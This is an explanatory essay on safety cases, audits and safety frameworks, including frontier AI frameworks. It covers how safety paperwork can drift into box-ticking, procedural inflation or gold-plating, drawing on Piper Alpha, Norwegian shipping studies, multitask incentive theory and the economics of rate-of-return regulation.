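# Safety documentation and its incentives: when safety cases, audits and frameworks add cost instead of reducing risk

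## Why regulators ask for proof of process

Much safety regulation relies on documents that firms write about themselves. Before running a platform in the British North Sea, an oil company must send the regulator a written argument that the platform is safe enough, and the regulator must accept it. An American meat packer must write down where contamination could enter its production line and what it will do at each point. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) publish policies on severe risks, and some legislators now require them to. A firm complies with such rules by showing that it followed a process of looking for hazards, planning against them and keeping records.

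A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For an oil platform, one objective might be that the crew can survive a fire long enough to leave. The operator would argue that the accommodation block can shelter everyone for as long as an evacuation takes, and offer fire tests and smoke calculations as evidence. The scope would be the crew size and layout for which the argument holds. The reviewer starts by assuming that the platform is unsafe, and the operator has to show otherwise.

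In an audit, someone other than those responsible examines whether a firm meets stated requirements. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has tried using private auditors, including insurers' engineers, to check whether chemical plants comply with its accident-prevention rules.

A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks. The term comes from AI, where a developer typically names a dangerous capability, such as helping a user to make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and lists the extra safeguards it will add if a model crosses that threshold. The framework covers every frontier model the company builds, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues add that to make a safety case, a developer must explain why keeping to its framework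 avoids unacceptable risk, as well as show that it kept to it.

### Where a rule can act

Coglianese and Lazer divide any organisation's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage at which the government intervenes.

| Stage | Coglianese and Lazer's term | What the firm must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Management-based | Analyse its hazards and plan against them | A meat plant picks the points where it can control contamination and sets a limit for each |
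| Acting | Technology-based | Use a given device or follow a given step | An appointed person tests every safety device on a power press after the tools have changed |
| Output | Performance-based | Achieve a measured result | An employer keeps workers' exposure to a chemical below a limit, by whatever means |

Process-based rules regulate planning by requiring a firm to plan, assess, document or review, without specifying the result. Outcome-based rules regulate output. They include pollution taxes and tradeable permits, because the government still has to measure what each firm emits. Technology-based rules belong to neither group because they directly specify what the firm must do.

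American food rules show how much a planning rule can require. A processor draws a flow chart of its production, lists the hazards at each stage, and chooses the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce them. It sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it, writes down what staff will do if a reading goes over the limit, and keeps records of all this for inspectors. The processor chooses these limits and methods itself, but the US Department of Agriculture also sets its own limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

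A requirement to write a safety case is a process-based rule, although the case itself argues for an outcome, that the system is safe enough. The firm complies by producing an argument that the regulator accepts, and it can do so years before anyone learns whether the argument was right. In Britain the requirement also becomes close to a technology-based rule, because the operator in effect writes its own detailed regulations. Wilkinson (2002), then an Australian offshore safety official, points out in *Safety Cases* that once the regulator accepts a case, the operator commits an offence by running the installation in any other way.

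### Why regulators settle for process

In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, the choice of regulation depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result it cares about, and on how similar firms are to one another and over time. Where measurement is cheap, a performance rule lets each firm find its own least costly method. Where firms use much the same equipment year after year, the government can work out one good solution and require everyone to adopt it. Power presses are an example. Wilkinson says Britain's detailed 1965 press rules and active inspectors are widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he doubts that anyone has studied the causes closely. If results are hard to measure and firms differ, neither approach works well, and the remaining option is to require firms to plan.

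Hazardous firms differ widely. The American rule on managing dangerous chemical processes covers more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical plants to public wastewater works. Even among fruit juice makers, the US Food and Drug Administration found no two with the same ingredients, technique and premises. The people who run a plant know the weak points of its equipment and notice when conditions change, and an inspector who visits once a year is unlikely to know as much. But they have no strong reason to share what they know, or to look for hazards when the search costs more than the firm expects to save. A planning rule lets the regulator require them to look for hazards anyway.

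Technology also changes faster than fixed rules. A regulator that orders firms to install a particular device removes their reason to develop a better one, and the order may stay in force long after the device is obsolete. This problem is acute in AI. Buhl and colleagues argue that very specific commitments made in advance may not suit future systems, because developers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast.

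Regulators also ask for proof of process because disasters are rare, and a regulator that waits for outcomes may have nothing to measure until people have died. A chemical plant can store its materials badly for years without an explosion, and no laboratory test exists for safe storage. Tests do exist for food, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back.

These reasons are good, but as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, a government that cannot measure safety or prescribe how to achieve it may also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. The Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversees. When it reviewed 47 of those plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations of the planning rules in 44, nearly always because the firm's analysis of hazards was incomplete. The inspectors on site could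 check whether a plant followed its plan, but generally lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry still fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the rules came in, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the plans from that of other changes.

### How the safety case arose in Britain

Safety cases go back furthest in the nuclear industry, where a standard condition of a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires the operator to maintain one. The ideas behind safety cases in other industries came from a committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. The committee held that those who create risks should control them, and that regulations should set goals and let firms decide how to meet them.

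In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough killed 28 workers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's new workplace safety regulator, convened a panel of experts. In 1976 the panel proposed that operators of dangerous sites should notify the authorities, assess and control their own hazards, and prepare for the accidents they failed to prevent. That year a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, and European governments later adopted a directive that drew on the British ideas. Britain implemented it through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984. Manufacturers had to write a safety report on their dangerous substances, their management system, the major accidents that could happen and the measures against them. Williams (1992) recalls that this report caused more concern and difficulty at first than any other part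 of the regulations.

The 1984 regulations did not apply in the North Sea. According to *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991), the Department of Energy enforced a rigid set of rules there, the same for every installation, and its inspectors checked compliance on visits.

On 6 July 1988 the night shift on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its relief line. Light liquid hydrocarbons leaked and exploded, and the explosions and fires killed 167 men. Vielvoye (1990) reported the findings of the public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge. Piper Alpha had a permit-to-work system, a written procedure that should have warned the night shift about the valve, and managers had taken the absence of complaints as proof that it worked. Government inspectors had visited in June 1987 and June 1988, but Cullen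 called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety".

Cullen criticised the rules as well as the inspectors. He found that many rules imposed solutions when they should have set objectives, and had fallen behind the technology. Companies risked putting compliance ahead of safety in the wider sense, and sound innovations suffered. He wanted to keep detailed rules in some areas, but the main one of his 106 recommendations was that every operator should make a safety case for each installation and update it regularly. According to HSE, the resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993.

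Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, explained how the new regime differed from the onshore one. Barrell ran HSE's offshore division, and so had a stake in the regime's success. Under the 1984 onshore regulations, a manufacturer only had to supply information. An offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and HSE had to accept or refuse the demonstration. The operator also had to consider all the activities on a platform together, since a fire in one module could cut the power to another. It had to arrange audits of its safety management by people independent of the managers in charge, which partly answered the objection that Piper Alpha had procedures too. To pay for the regime, the government planned to raise the offshore regulator's funding from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

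The best evidence that the change was an improvement is what operators found while writing their safety cases. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform whose operator realised while preparing its case that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. Another company moved its crew's quarters to a new structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, basing the length on the predicted effects of a pipe failure. A 1995 Aberdeen University study also found a positive impact on safety, though the gains it listed were in awareness, management and the targeting of spending. Wilkinson concedes that major accidents are too rare to judge early on whether safety cases prevent them.

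### How safe is safe enough

British law places these duties on the dutyholder, the firm or body legally responsible for controlling a risk. For an oil platform, that is the operator or owner. Accepting the operator's safety case does not transfer responsibility for the platform to HSE.

The dutyholder must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains the phrase to new inspectors through *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may decline a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

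In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a firm adopts a precaution if its cost, C, is less than the value of the harm it averts, B. Under ALARP, the firm must adopt the precaution unless C exceeds B multiplied by some factor greater than one, which rises with the size of the risk. If the factor were three, a firm would have to spend £2 million on a precaution worth £1 million. HSE gives no formula for the factor. Its inspectors usually compare the firm's measures with recognised good practice, and use explicit calculation mainly for high hazards and new technologies. ALARP does not require zero risk or every conceivable safeguard, but the dutyholder has to prove that it has done enough, which takes a good deal of writing for a complex plant.

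### What one more page is worth

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two steps. Planning costs the firm C<sub>p</sub>. The firm faces an expected penalty of P<sub>1</sub> if it does not plan, and P<sub>2</sub> if it plans but does not carry out the plan. Carrying out the plan brings a gain or loss M, which the firm learns only after planning. It will then carry out the plan if M is greater than −P<sub>2</sub>, meaning that any loss is smaller than the expected penalty for inaction. It will plan in the first place only if its expected gain from the plan plus the avoided penalty P<sub>1</sub> exceeds C<sub>p</sub>.

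In their example, an analysis has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a change that saves the firm $1 million. It is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the analysis uncovers a hazard the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million, the average value falls to minus $100,000. The firm would then rather not do the analysis unless it faces a penalty for failing to plan. If it has to do the analysis, it has a reason to leave out of the plan any hazard that is expensive to fix and hard for an inspector to spot.

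A page of safety documentation may help a firm avoid a penalty or win permission to operate, or it may lead someone to notice a pipe on the platform that lacks a shutdown valve. Only the last makes the platform less dangerous, and only if the firm fits the valve. Wilkinson reports that regulators have met well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were. Human Factors 101 quotes Cullen as later saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft missed the danger that killed 14 people in 2006, which suggests that people can easily produce a safety case without doing that thinking. The questions to ask of any document a regulator demands are therefore what the firm gains from one more page and whether that page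 makes anyone safer.

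## Too much procedure and empty procedure are different failures

Critics of safety paperwork often say both that there is too much of it and that it is meaningless. These are separate problems, and a regulator that confuses them may worsen one while trying to fix the other. For example, a firm that copies its risk assessments from elsewhere will respond to a demand for longer assessments by copying more text.

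Gold-plating is spending on equipment or protective measures beyond the point where the benefit justifies the cost. A chemical plant that adds a fourth backup pump, when three already make failure extremely unlikely, becomes very slightly safer at great expense. Procedural inflation is growth in documents, reviews and approvals beyond what improves decisions about risk. The same plant might send its choice of pumps to a fifth committee after four have agreed. Box-ticking is meeting the form of a requirement with as little effort as possible while leaving the risk unchanged. The plant might copy another site's risk assessment and change the name on the cover.

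### Who pays for the extra page

A firm that pays for its own safety work will stop once it has satisfied the regulator, unless further work would save it money by preventing accidents. Gold-plating (buying unnecessary equipment) and procedural inflation (adding unnecessary committees) therefore occur only when someone else pays. The payer may be a client that reimburses a contractor's costs, or the customers of a monopoly whose regulator lets it earn a set percentage on its capital. Box-ticking arises when the firm pays for the documents itself and would gain little from reducing the risk.

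Norwegian coastal shipping fits this account. *How deregulation can become overregulation* (Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues) analyses interviews from 2017 with 10 ship navigators and 35 salmon farm employees. The shipping companies have thin margins, and to stay in business they need a certificate under the ISM Code, the international rules on safety management for ships. They typically look for the cheapest system that might pass the audit, and many buy a ready-made one from consultants. One chief officer recalled throwing away some simple sheets and getting 23 binders instead. Another said the company had bought procedures written for a large offshore vessel, which matched neither the crew's operations nor their training. Box-ticking can therefore produce a lot of paper, since standard binders may cost the owner less than a short manual that fits the ship.

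The salmon farms are harder to explain. They are very profitable and pay for their own paperwork, yet they too write procedures that few people read. One safety manager did not expect staff to use them. An operational manager explained that if something went wrong during a task that had no written procedure, "one gets hung". The most likely explanation is that a manager who orders a procedure gains protection from blame, while the company pays for it and the crew loses time. Procedural inflation thus requires that someone other than the decision-maker pays, and the decision-maker may be a manager inside the firm.

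Something similar may happen in any large company. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, cites BP's 2008 warning that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively. The Macondo oil well blew out two years later. It also happens between companies. RMIT's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems*, an Australian university project on construction, traced much of the useless safety activity at one level of a supply chain to demands from another level, such as a client's demands on a contractor.

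The Norwegian interviews show how these pressures work but don't measure how common the problem is. Størkersen and colleagues used only what people told them about excessive safety management and left out positive experiences. Some farm staff also valued the extra demands. One operational manager said frequent private audits made the crew practise small things they would otherwise neglect.

### Reward the visible task and effort leaves the invisible one

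The economic theory behind box-ticking comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They start by asking why few home renovation contracts include a bonus for finishing on time, even though builders often finish late and delays are miserable for the homeowner.

Suppose the builder divides the working day between speed, which the owner can measure, and care over details, which the owner cannot. Both are equally tiring, and for a fixed wage the builder will work a certain number of hours, divided however the owner wishes. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, the builder moves every hour to speed, because care earns nothing extra. If a job done without any care is worthless, the owner does best to offer no bonus at all. Commercial construction contracts do often reward timely completion. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the work being more standardised,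 which lets buyers specify and check its quality.

The complete collapse of care depends on the assumption that the two tasks are perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the measured task can be measured without error and the agent does some of both tasks, the best reward for an hour of the measured task is

α = B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>2</sub> × (C<sub>12</sub> / C<sub>22</sub>)

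B<sub>1</sub> is the value of one more hour on the measured task, and B<sub>2</sub> is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how the agent's costs change with effort, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra hour of measured work.

Suppose a regulator measures documents but not engineering. Say an extra hour of documents is worth $500 to the public, an hour of engineering is worth $4,000, and each hour of documents displaces a quarter of an hour of engineering. The best reward for an hour of documents is then $500 − $1,000, or −$500, so the regulator should discourage further documents even though they have some value. But if writing documents makes engineering easier, so that each hour leads to an extra quarter of an hour of engineering, the best reward rises to $1,500.

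Much of the disagreement about safety paperwork is over whether it helps or hinders practical work. One North Sea operator noticed missing shutdown valves while writing its safety case. But the captain of a Norwegian bulk carrier complained to Størkersen and colleagues that paperwork took time better spent on being "a good sailor".

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from outside safety. When individual sales are hard to measure, makers of electronic components tend to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no incentive pay, perhaps because a bonus would tempt them to neglect the long-term value of the business.

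Some accident statistics are consistent with the theory. *One size fits all* (Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik, 2017) reports that on Norwegian passenger vessels personal injuries have fallen while ship accidents have risen. According to the later interview study, their explanation is that documentation may benefit the crew but can add to risk when navigators have to do it. The diverging trends cannot establish that paperwork caused the accidents, but they are a reason not to judge a safety regime by injuries alone.

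### One project, three ways of paying for it

Suppose an hour of skilled work costs $1,000, and a regulator will approve a project only after seeing documents that take 200 hours to prepare. Approval is worth $1 million to the project's owner. Another 300 hours of engineering would cost $300,000 and cut the expected losses from accidents by $2 million, so for the public it is well worth doing. But the regulator cannot tell whether anyone has done it.

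Three kinds of firm might do the work. The first bears only 5 per cent of the losses from an accident, perhaps because most of the damage would fall on neighbours who could not win compensation in court. The second is a contractor that bears none of the losses and charges its client its costs plus 10 per cent. The third bears all the losses.

| Firm | Net gain from 200 hours of documents | Net gain from 300 hours of engineering | What it does |
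|---|---|---|---|
| Bears 5% of losses | $800,000 | −$200,000 | Documents only |
| Contractor on cost plus 10% | $20,000 | $30,000 | Both, then any further hours the client will pay for |
| Bears all losses | $800,000 | $1.7 million | Both, then stops |

The firm that bears 5 per cent of the losses would save itself only $100,000 by spending $300,000 on engineering, so it writes the documents and skips the engineering. If a standard set of documents costing $40,000 would pass, the firm will buy that instead and save $160,000 by box-ticking. Doubling the required documents to 400 hours would cost the firm another $200,000 and still leave the engineering undone. The firm would do the engineering if it bore more than 15 per cent of the losses, because its own saving would then exceed $300,000.

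The contractor does the valuable engineering because it earns $100 on every hour it can bill, not because the work improves safety. It would also earn $30,000 from a further 300 hours of engineering that cut losses by only $50,000 (gold-plating), or from 300 hours of documents that nobody needs (procedural inflation). If the client caps the job at 500 hours, the contractor makes $50,000 whether it divides them between documents and engineering or spends them all on documents. The outcome then depends on which hours the client finds easier to check, and those are usually the hours spent on documents.

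A firm that bears all the losses does the engineering unprompted. It doesn't want to spend more than 200 hours writing documents, and if the remaining documents taught it nothing, even this firm would buy the $40,000 set. Thin paperwork is therefore poor evidence of box-ticking unless the engineering is missing too.

In the same example, a documentation rule could succeed if the regulator could recognise the engineering and refused approval without it. The firm bearing 5 per cent of the losses would then spend $500,000 to gain $1.1 million, so it would do both the documents and the engineering. The rule works because the reviewer can tell good engineering from bad, and additional pages help only if they make that easier. Qualified staff time may also be limited. If a firm has only 400 hours of it before the launch date, the documents leave 200 for engineering that needs 300, and even a firm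 that bears every loss must delay the launch or go without the full engineering.

### When the documents and the work come apart

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A firm can do this by hiring safety staff to write its safety documents. That protects its engineers' time, but it also makes the documents more likely to differ from how the work is done. For example, office-based safety professionals usually write the salmon farms' procedures.

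Sociologists call this separation decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that society has fixed ideas of what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety programme. An organisation that adopts these gains legitimacy, resources and a better defence against claims of negligence, whether or not they help it do its work. But the accepted structures often get in the way of efficient work. Organisations cope by leaving a gap between the formal structure and what people do each day, and by relying on confidence and good faith instead of inspecting, so the gap can exist without anyone lying. The argument is theoretical and rests on earlier studies of organisations, which found that staff often broke rules and left decisions unimplemented.

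Power's *The Audit Society* extended this kind of argument to auditing itself. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, which Power attributes to political demands for accountability and control. The book interprets a broad trend and does not measure how audits affect performance. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers critics who asked what mechanism makes such effects persist by pointing to a later model of how audit trails shape organisations.

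The Norwegian ships provide a small example of such a mechanism. When an auditor finds a fault, the company has to "close" the case, and it commonly does so by adding a new procedure, which takes little effort and will satisfy the auditor next time. An auditor faulted one ship for not planning each voyage, although all its voyages were the same. Blewett and O'Keeffe's *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* describes related failures in South Australian safety audits, including paperwork produced just for the audit and organisations that pursue the audit score instead of safety.

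*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing a risk assessment or holding a safety meeting, from the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to measure, so organisations rely on evidence that people have done safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that this work can still serve a purpose when it prevents no injuries, because without it an organisation could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and might not be able to operate at all.

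Their paper sets out a conceptual model. The observational evidence comes from *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), a study of safety professionals at work. These professionals mostly administered rules, demonstrated safety to others and promoted it among colleagues. They found it hard to get physical changes made to the workplace, and often could not say what a given task was for.

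Documents may even increase danger. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, use the term "enabling device" for a document that allows work to start, such as a plan required by a contract. Once the plan exists, people may believe that someone has dealt with the risk, even though the plan has only allowed work to begin. This paper is also theoretical, so it describes how harm could occur but not how often it does.

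The resulting buildup is called "safety clutter". *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, traces the term to a 2018 paper by Rae and others, which used it for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. That paper identified three sources: duplicating an activity, applying it where it does not belong, and specifying it in needless detail. Clutter can come from procedural inflation or from box-ticking, as the 23 binders show, so finding it is not enough to identify which incentive to fix.

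Raheemy and colleagues held three full-day discussions with 29 construction safety experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 North American sites. They define clutter more narrowly, as waste within a safety activity. One supervisor described a crew that heard the same heat warning for the same task in three meetings on one day. The warning was useful, and only the repetition was clutter. The researchers call this "conditional clutter" because better design could remove it, and they reserve "pure clutter" for content that is wrong or obsolete. Workers also said that managers add requirements after an accident and rarely remove any.

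This research is good evidence of what experienced people find wasteful, but weak evidence about accidents. Raheemy and colleagues did not test whether any activity prevents injuries, and they accept that nobody has established a causal link between clutter and serious injuries. Dekker, a prominent critic of safety bureaucracy, cites a panel of construction experts who ranked written safety plans, record-keeping and emergency planning among the least worthwhile measures, but their ranking is also opinion. He concedes that regulation and standardisation brought large gains in safety during the twentieth century.

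### Testing a single document

Four questions help distinguish a useful document from an empty one. Could it have reached a negative conclusion? Did it change a decision? Do the people who operate the system use it? Would anyone notice if it disappeared?

An analysis that was bound to conclude that the system is safe provides no information, however thorough it looks. Researchers call this probative blindness when the analysis still makes people more confident. An untested emergency plan has the same weakness. A drill could reveal its flaws, but Dekker notes that organisations seldom test such plans against reality.

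Whether operators use a document matters most for instructions. A fire analysis that led a company to move the crew's living quarters has served its purpose even if the crew never reads it. But a checklist for restarting a pump has almost certainly failed if nobody uses it.

If work cannot start without a permit, people notice at once when it is missing, so the question is whether anyone would miss it for another reason. One way to find out is to remove documents and watch what happens. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports on a trial at Logan Water, an Australian utility, where researchers found that safety documents had little to do with keeping crews safe and that removing clutter raised productivity. However, the crews were doing highly repetitive work and would already have known its hazards well. RMIT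 warns that removing clutter is risky without evidence about the consequences.

A long safety case that exposes one fatal flaw is harder to judge. Suppose engineers write a 1,000-page safety case and, on page 612, discover a fault that would have destroyed the plant. The safety case could have come out negative, and it changed a decision. That alone does not justify the other 999 pages, but they were not necessarily wasted, because the engineers could not have known in advance where the fault lay. If each analysis costs $50,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would cost $20 million, it is worth $200,000 on average, four times its cost, even though 99 in every 100 such analyses will change nothing. It is therefore fairer to judge a whole class of analyses by whether it has changed decisions over several years. Pages that merely repeat the regulations could never have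 revealed a fault, so the discovery on page 612 does not justify them.

Some records can reduce risk even though nobody uses them until after an accident. A recording of control-room conversations changes no decisions on an ordinary day, but after an explosion it may be the only way to learn what the night shift knew when it restarted a pump, and other plants can then correct the same mistake. Because those plants get much of the benefit, a firm that pays for its own records will tend to keep too few, and a regulator has good reason to require them. Researchers at the London School of Economics warn that people who manage risk may become distracted by how their records will look to a later inquiry. A good way to judge such a record is by what an investigator could learn from it. The recording would help to explain the explosion, whereas many of the salmon farms' procedures would show only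 that the company had told its staff to be careful.

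## Gold-plating under rate-of-return regulation

The best-known economic theory of gold-plating concerns companies that supply electricity, gas or other services as local monopolies. Under rate-of-return regulation, a public commission lets such a company charge enough to recover its operating costs and earn a set percentage on its capital. Customers cannot buy elsewhere, so they pay for whatever spending the commission accepts. The theory might also explain why some firms write too many safety documents, but it was developed for equipment, which differs from documents in important ways.

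Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, describe how the system works in the United States, where investor-owned companies serve three-quarters of electricity and gas customers. A company sends the state commission its planned spending. The commission decides which costs are prudent and sets prices to cover them, typically using the costs of a single "test year". The company's power lines, substations, pipelines, trucks and offices make up its rate base, the capital on which it may earn the allowed return. With a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8 per cent, it may collect $800 million a year for its lenders and shareholders. Customers also repay operating costs such as fuel and wages, but the company earns no return on them.

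### Why a capped return favours capital

In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson considered a monopoly whose regulator caps its return on capital at a rate above what the capital costs. Suppose the monopoly generates electricity from capital and fuel. Let K be its capital in dollars, F the tonnes of fuel it burns, c the price of a tonne, and R its revenue from selling the electricity. Let r be the cost of capital, meaning the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on each dollar. The company's profit, π, is then

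π = R − cF − rK

Let s be the return that the regulator allows, with s greater than r. The cap means that whatever remains after paying for fuel cannot exceed s for each dollar of capital:

R − cF ≤ sK

A company that could earn more without the cap will go right up to it, so R − cF equals sK. Putting this into the first equation gives

π = (s − r)K

Profit now depends only on the amount of capital. If the allowed return, s, is 10 per cent and the cost of capital, r, is 8 per cent, each extra $100 million of rate base brings in $10 million a year and costs $8 million, leaving $2 million for shareholders.

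The company cannot expand for ever, because customers must buy enough electricity, at a high enough price, to supply the allowed return. To find where it stops, economists maximise profit subject to the cap. Let λ (lambda) be the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it keep one more dollar of revenue. When the cap restrains the company, λ lies between zero and one. The solution has two conditions:

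R<sub>F</sub> = c

R<sub>K</sub> = r − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (s − r)

R<sub>F</sub> is the revenue from one more tonne of fuel, and R<sub>K</sub> is the yearly revenue from one more dollar of capital. The company buys fuel until the last tonne brings in only what it costs, as any firm would. But it keeps adding capital even when the last dollar brings in less than its true cost, r.

Dividing the second condition by the first shows how the company trades capital against fuel. Let G<sub>K</sub> and G<sub>F</sub> be the extra electricity from one more dollar of capital and from one more tonne of fuel. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, writes the result as

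G<sub>K</sub> / G<sub>F</sub> = (r / c) × [1 − (λ / (1 − λ)) × ((s − r) / r)]

A company producing electricity as cheaply as possible would make this ratio equal to r/c. The regulated company's ratio is lower because the part in square brackets is less than one. Since each extra dollar of capital adds less electricity than the one before, a lower ratio means the company uses more capital and less fuel than the cheapest method uses.

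For example, if λ is 0.5, the company behaves as though capital cost 6 per cent a year instead of 8. Suppose a $100 million boiler would save $7 million of fuel a year. An efficient firm would not buy it, because the capital costs $8 million a year. The regulated company buys it. Its allowed return rises by $10 million and its fuel bill falls by $7 million, so it may charge customers $3 million more. Of that, $2 million is profit and $1 million is the amount by which the boiler's capital cost exceeds the fuel saving.

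The incentive to gold-plate exists only if s is greater than r. If the two are equal, extra capital adds nothing to profit. If s is below r, the company loses money on every new investment and would rather let its plant run down, which could be far more dangerous than gold-plating.

### Too much capital is different from waste

The basic model does not generally predict that a company will buy things that do nothing. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a boiler that is a poor bargain or on an empty office tower. Both would add the same amount to the rate base, but only the boiler would also save fuel or produce electricity to sell, so the company chooses the boiler. It might want the tower too if it had run out of useful projects and the commission would still make customers pay for it, but that would be a failure of the commission's review, which the basic model leaves out.

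The company also doesn't gain by wasting operating money. If λ is 0.5, each dollar it wastes on fuel lowers its profit by 50 cents. But Cicala points out that managers bear the whole cost of hunting for cheaper fuel, while the company keeps only the fraction 1 − λ of the savings. Suppose $600,000 worth of managers' effort would cut the fuel bill by $1 million. An unregulated plant would make the effort, but this one would not, because it would keep only $500,000. Such slackness may be as costly to customers as gold-plating, but it comes from a weak incentive to save rather than an incentive to spend.

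### Why the early tests settled little

In the 1970s several economists tested whether American electricity companies used too much capital, as the Averch-Johnson model predicts. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987) lists Courville (1974), Spann (1974) and Petersen (1975) among the studies that found that companies did. Each study adapted the model to the available data.

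A method that Atkinson and Halvorsen developed in 1984 shows how such a test works. The researcher records how much capital, labour and fuel a company used and what it paid for each, then multiplies each price by an unknown constant and estimates which constants would make the company's choices the cheapest available. If every constant is one, the company is minimising its costs at market prices. If the constant for capital is 0.75 and the others are one, the company is acting as though capital were a quarter cheaper than it is.

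Dunkle Werner and Jarvis report that economists came to regard the evidence for the effect as quite weak, citing reviews by Joskow and Rose in 1989 and Joskow in 2005. Most studies were seriously limited because they compared different companies or states at one time, used data on single plants, or had small samples. A company far from any coal mine pays more for fuel and may sensibly spend more on efficient boilers, so in a comparison between states, the effect of geography could look like the effect of regulation. A plant that runs day and night may justify more capital than one that runs only on hot afternoons. The theory also concerns all of a company's capital, including its power lines, which studies of single plants leave out.

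These objections raise other possible explanations for the early results but don't show that the results were wrong. The best way to address the objections is to follow the same companies as their allowed returns change, or to compare neighbouring plants when only some of them leave regulation, and economists have since done both.

### What happens between reviews

Paul Joskow had raised a deeper objection in 1974. Averch and Johnson assumed that the regulator always keeps the company's return at the cap. Joskow reviewed American experience from the 1950s to the early 1970s and concluded that commissions mainly wanted to avoid conflict, which usually meant avoiding price rises. As long as prices stayed level or fell, a company could keep almost any return it earned. Commissions generally held a formal review only when a company asked to raise prices.

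Regulatory lag, the delay between a change in a company's costs and the matching change in its prices, gives the company a reason to save. If it cuts its yearly costs by $5 million just after a review, and the next review is three years away, it keeps $15 million. Price caps lengthen this delay on purpose. Lag also discourages paperwork, because a new committee that costs $1 million a year would take $3 million from shareholders over the same three years before customers start paying for it.

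Israilevich and Kowalewski tested Joskow's account on the seven main electricity companies in Ohio from 1965 to 1982. All seven were privately owned, burned coal and answered to the same commission, which removed some of the differences that had complicated earlier studies. Between 1965 and 1968 costs fell and the companies rarely asked for reviews. After 1976 costs rose steeply and reviews became frequent. The companies produced electricity less efficiently in 1974–82 than in 1965–73, as Joskow's account predicts. Regulation also slowed their adoption of better technology, but less so in the later period, which his account does not predict. With only seven companies, and an oil crisis at the start of the second period, the evidence is suggestive at best.

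Lag has become a weaker restraint for two reasons. When fuel prices soared in the 1970s, many commissions let companies pass fuel costs to customers automatically, without waiting for a review. Companies can also influence when reviews happen. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that companies with generous returns tended to wait longer before asking for a new review. Each extra year between reviews was associated with an increase of about 0.14 percentage points in the gap between a company's allowed return on shareholders' money and the yield on government bonds.

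### Plants that left regulation

In the late 1990s several American states required electricity companies to sell their power plants or transfer them to unregulated affiliates. The new owners sold electricity in a market and kept whatever they saved. Cicala used records from 1990 to 2009 to compare these plants with similar ones that remained regulated. The comparison plants lay within 200 miles and had burned the same type of coal in 1997. This controlled for geography, because neighbouring plants could buy from much the same mines.

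After the change, the price coal plants paid for fuel fell by about 12 per cent relative to their neighbours, while the price gas plants paid did not change. The same companies had owned both kinds of plant under the same rules, so regulation alone could not explain the difference. Gas is a uniform product with a public price, but coal varies and plants buy it under confidential contracts, so a commission struggles to tell whether a company is overpaying for it. The savings on coal are therefore evidence of slackness and hidden information more than of a preference for capital.

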